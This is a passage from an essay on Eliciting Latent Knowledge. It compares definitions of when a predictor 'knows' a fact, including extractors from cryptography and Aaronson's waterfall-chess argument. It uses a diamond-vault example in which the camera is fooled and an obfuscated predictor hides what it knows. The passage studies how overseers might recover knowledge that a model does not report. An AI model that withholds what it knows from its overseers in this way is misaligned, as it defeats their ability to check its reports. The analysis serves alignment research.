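The definition allows more time to extract the secret from a machine that barely does better than chance. Passing the test often enough guarantees that the secret can be extracted, so the definition doesn't include a separate judgement about what is going on inside the machine.

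By this definition, a predictor knows only what some efficient procedure can extract from it. If no extractor can get the factors of RSA-2048 out of the predictor, it doesn't know them, and the same is true of the theft. Applied to ELK, this would mean that computational hardness never prevents a reporter from giving an answer that the predictor knows, at least if the reporter is allowed as much computation as the extractor.

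With the limit on cost set at one forecast, the accounts give these results for the four facts:

| Fact | Everything that follows | Limited cost | Use in forecasts | Extractor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two doors | Known | Known | Known | Known |
| 26 × 37 = 962 | Known | Known | Known only if a forecast needs it | Known, by any machine |
| Factors of RSA-2048 | Known | Not known | Not known | Not known, if factoring is hard |
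| Theft behind the screen | Known if earlier footage settles it | Known if little inference remains | Not known | Known if an efficient procedure can recover it |

The second entry in the last column looks absurd because it counts a thermostat as knowing the product of 26 and 37. An extractor can multiply the numbers without any help, so it can output 962 while "using" the thermostat. Cryptographers avoid this by choosing secrets that are infeasible to compute without the machine. Aaronson suggests a more general remedy in a discussion of whether a waterfall could play chess. With a suitable labelling of its states, a waterfall's motion corresponds to good chess moves, but all the computation needed to find those moves would go into the labelling. He conjectures that any chess program that consults a waterfall could play equally well without it, using about the same resources.

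The experiment with planted formulas would make the same comparison by training some reporters without the predictor's activations. Such a test can't settle whether the predictor knows the product of 26 × 37, because a reporter that can multiply can compute it without those activations.

The result can also be hard to check. Anyone can verify the extractor's output of 7 by confirming that 2⁷ leaves a remainder of 13, but no equation confirms that a diamond was stolen. For a single yes-or-no question, one of the two possible outputs is always correct, so the existence of a procedure that outputs it isn't evidence of knowledge. As with L-knowledge, one has to require correct answers across many situations, and the owner can't check the answers in those where the camera has been fooled.

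It also matters whether the same extractor has to work for every machine. Schnorr's protocol has one that does, because its responses always follow the same equation. Trained networks share no such format. Suppose the vault's control system flashes an encrypted code that includes whether the diamond is there. A predictor with the key computes the diamond's status, encrypts it and correctly forecasts the flashes. But somebody has obfuscated the predictor so well that nobody can find the key or the status in it.

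Knowing the diamond's status improves the forecast, so by ARC's criteria the predictor very plausibly knows whether the diamond is there. If knowledge requires a single extractor that works for all predictors, this predictor probably doesn't know, and the owner would conclude that there is nothing to elicit from it, even though it uses the diamond's status in every forecast. The predictor does know if each predictor may have its own extractor, because some small program has the key built in, even if nobody can find that program.
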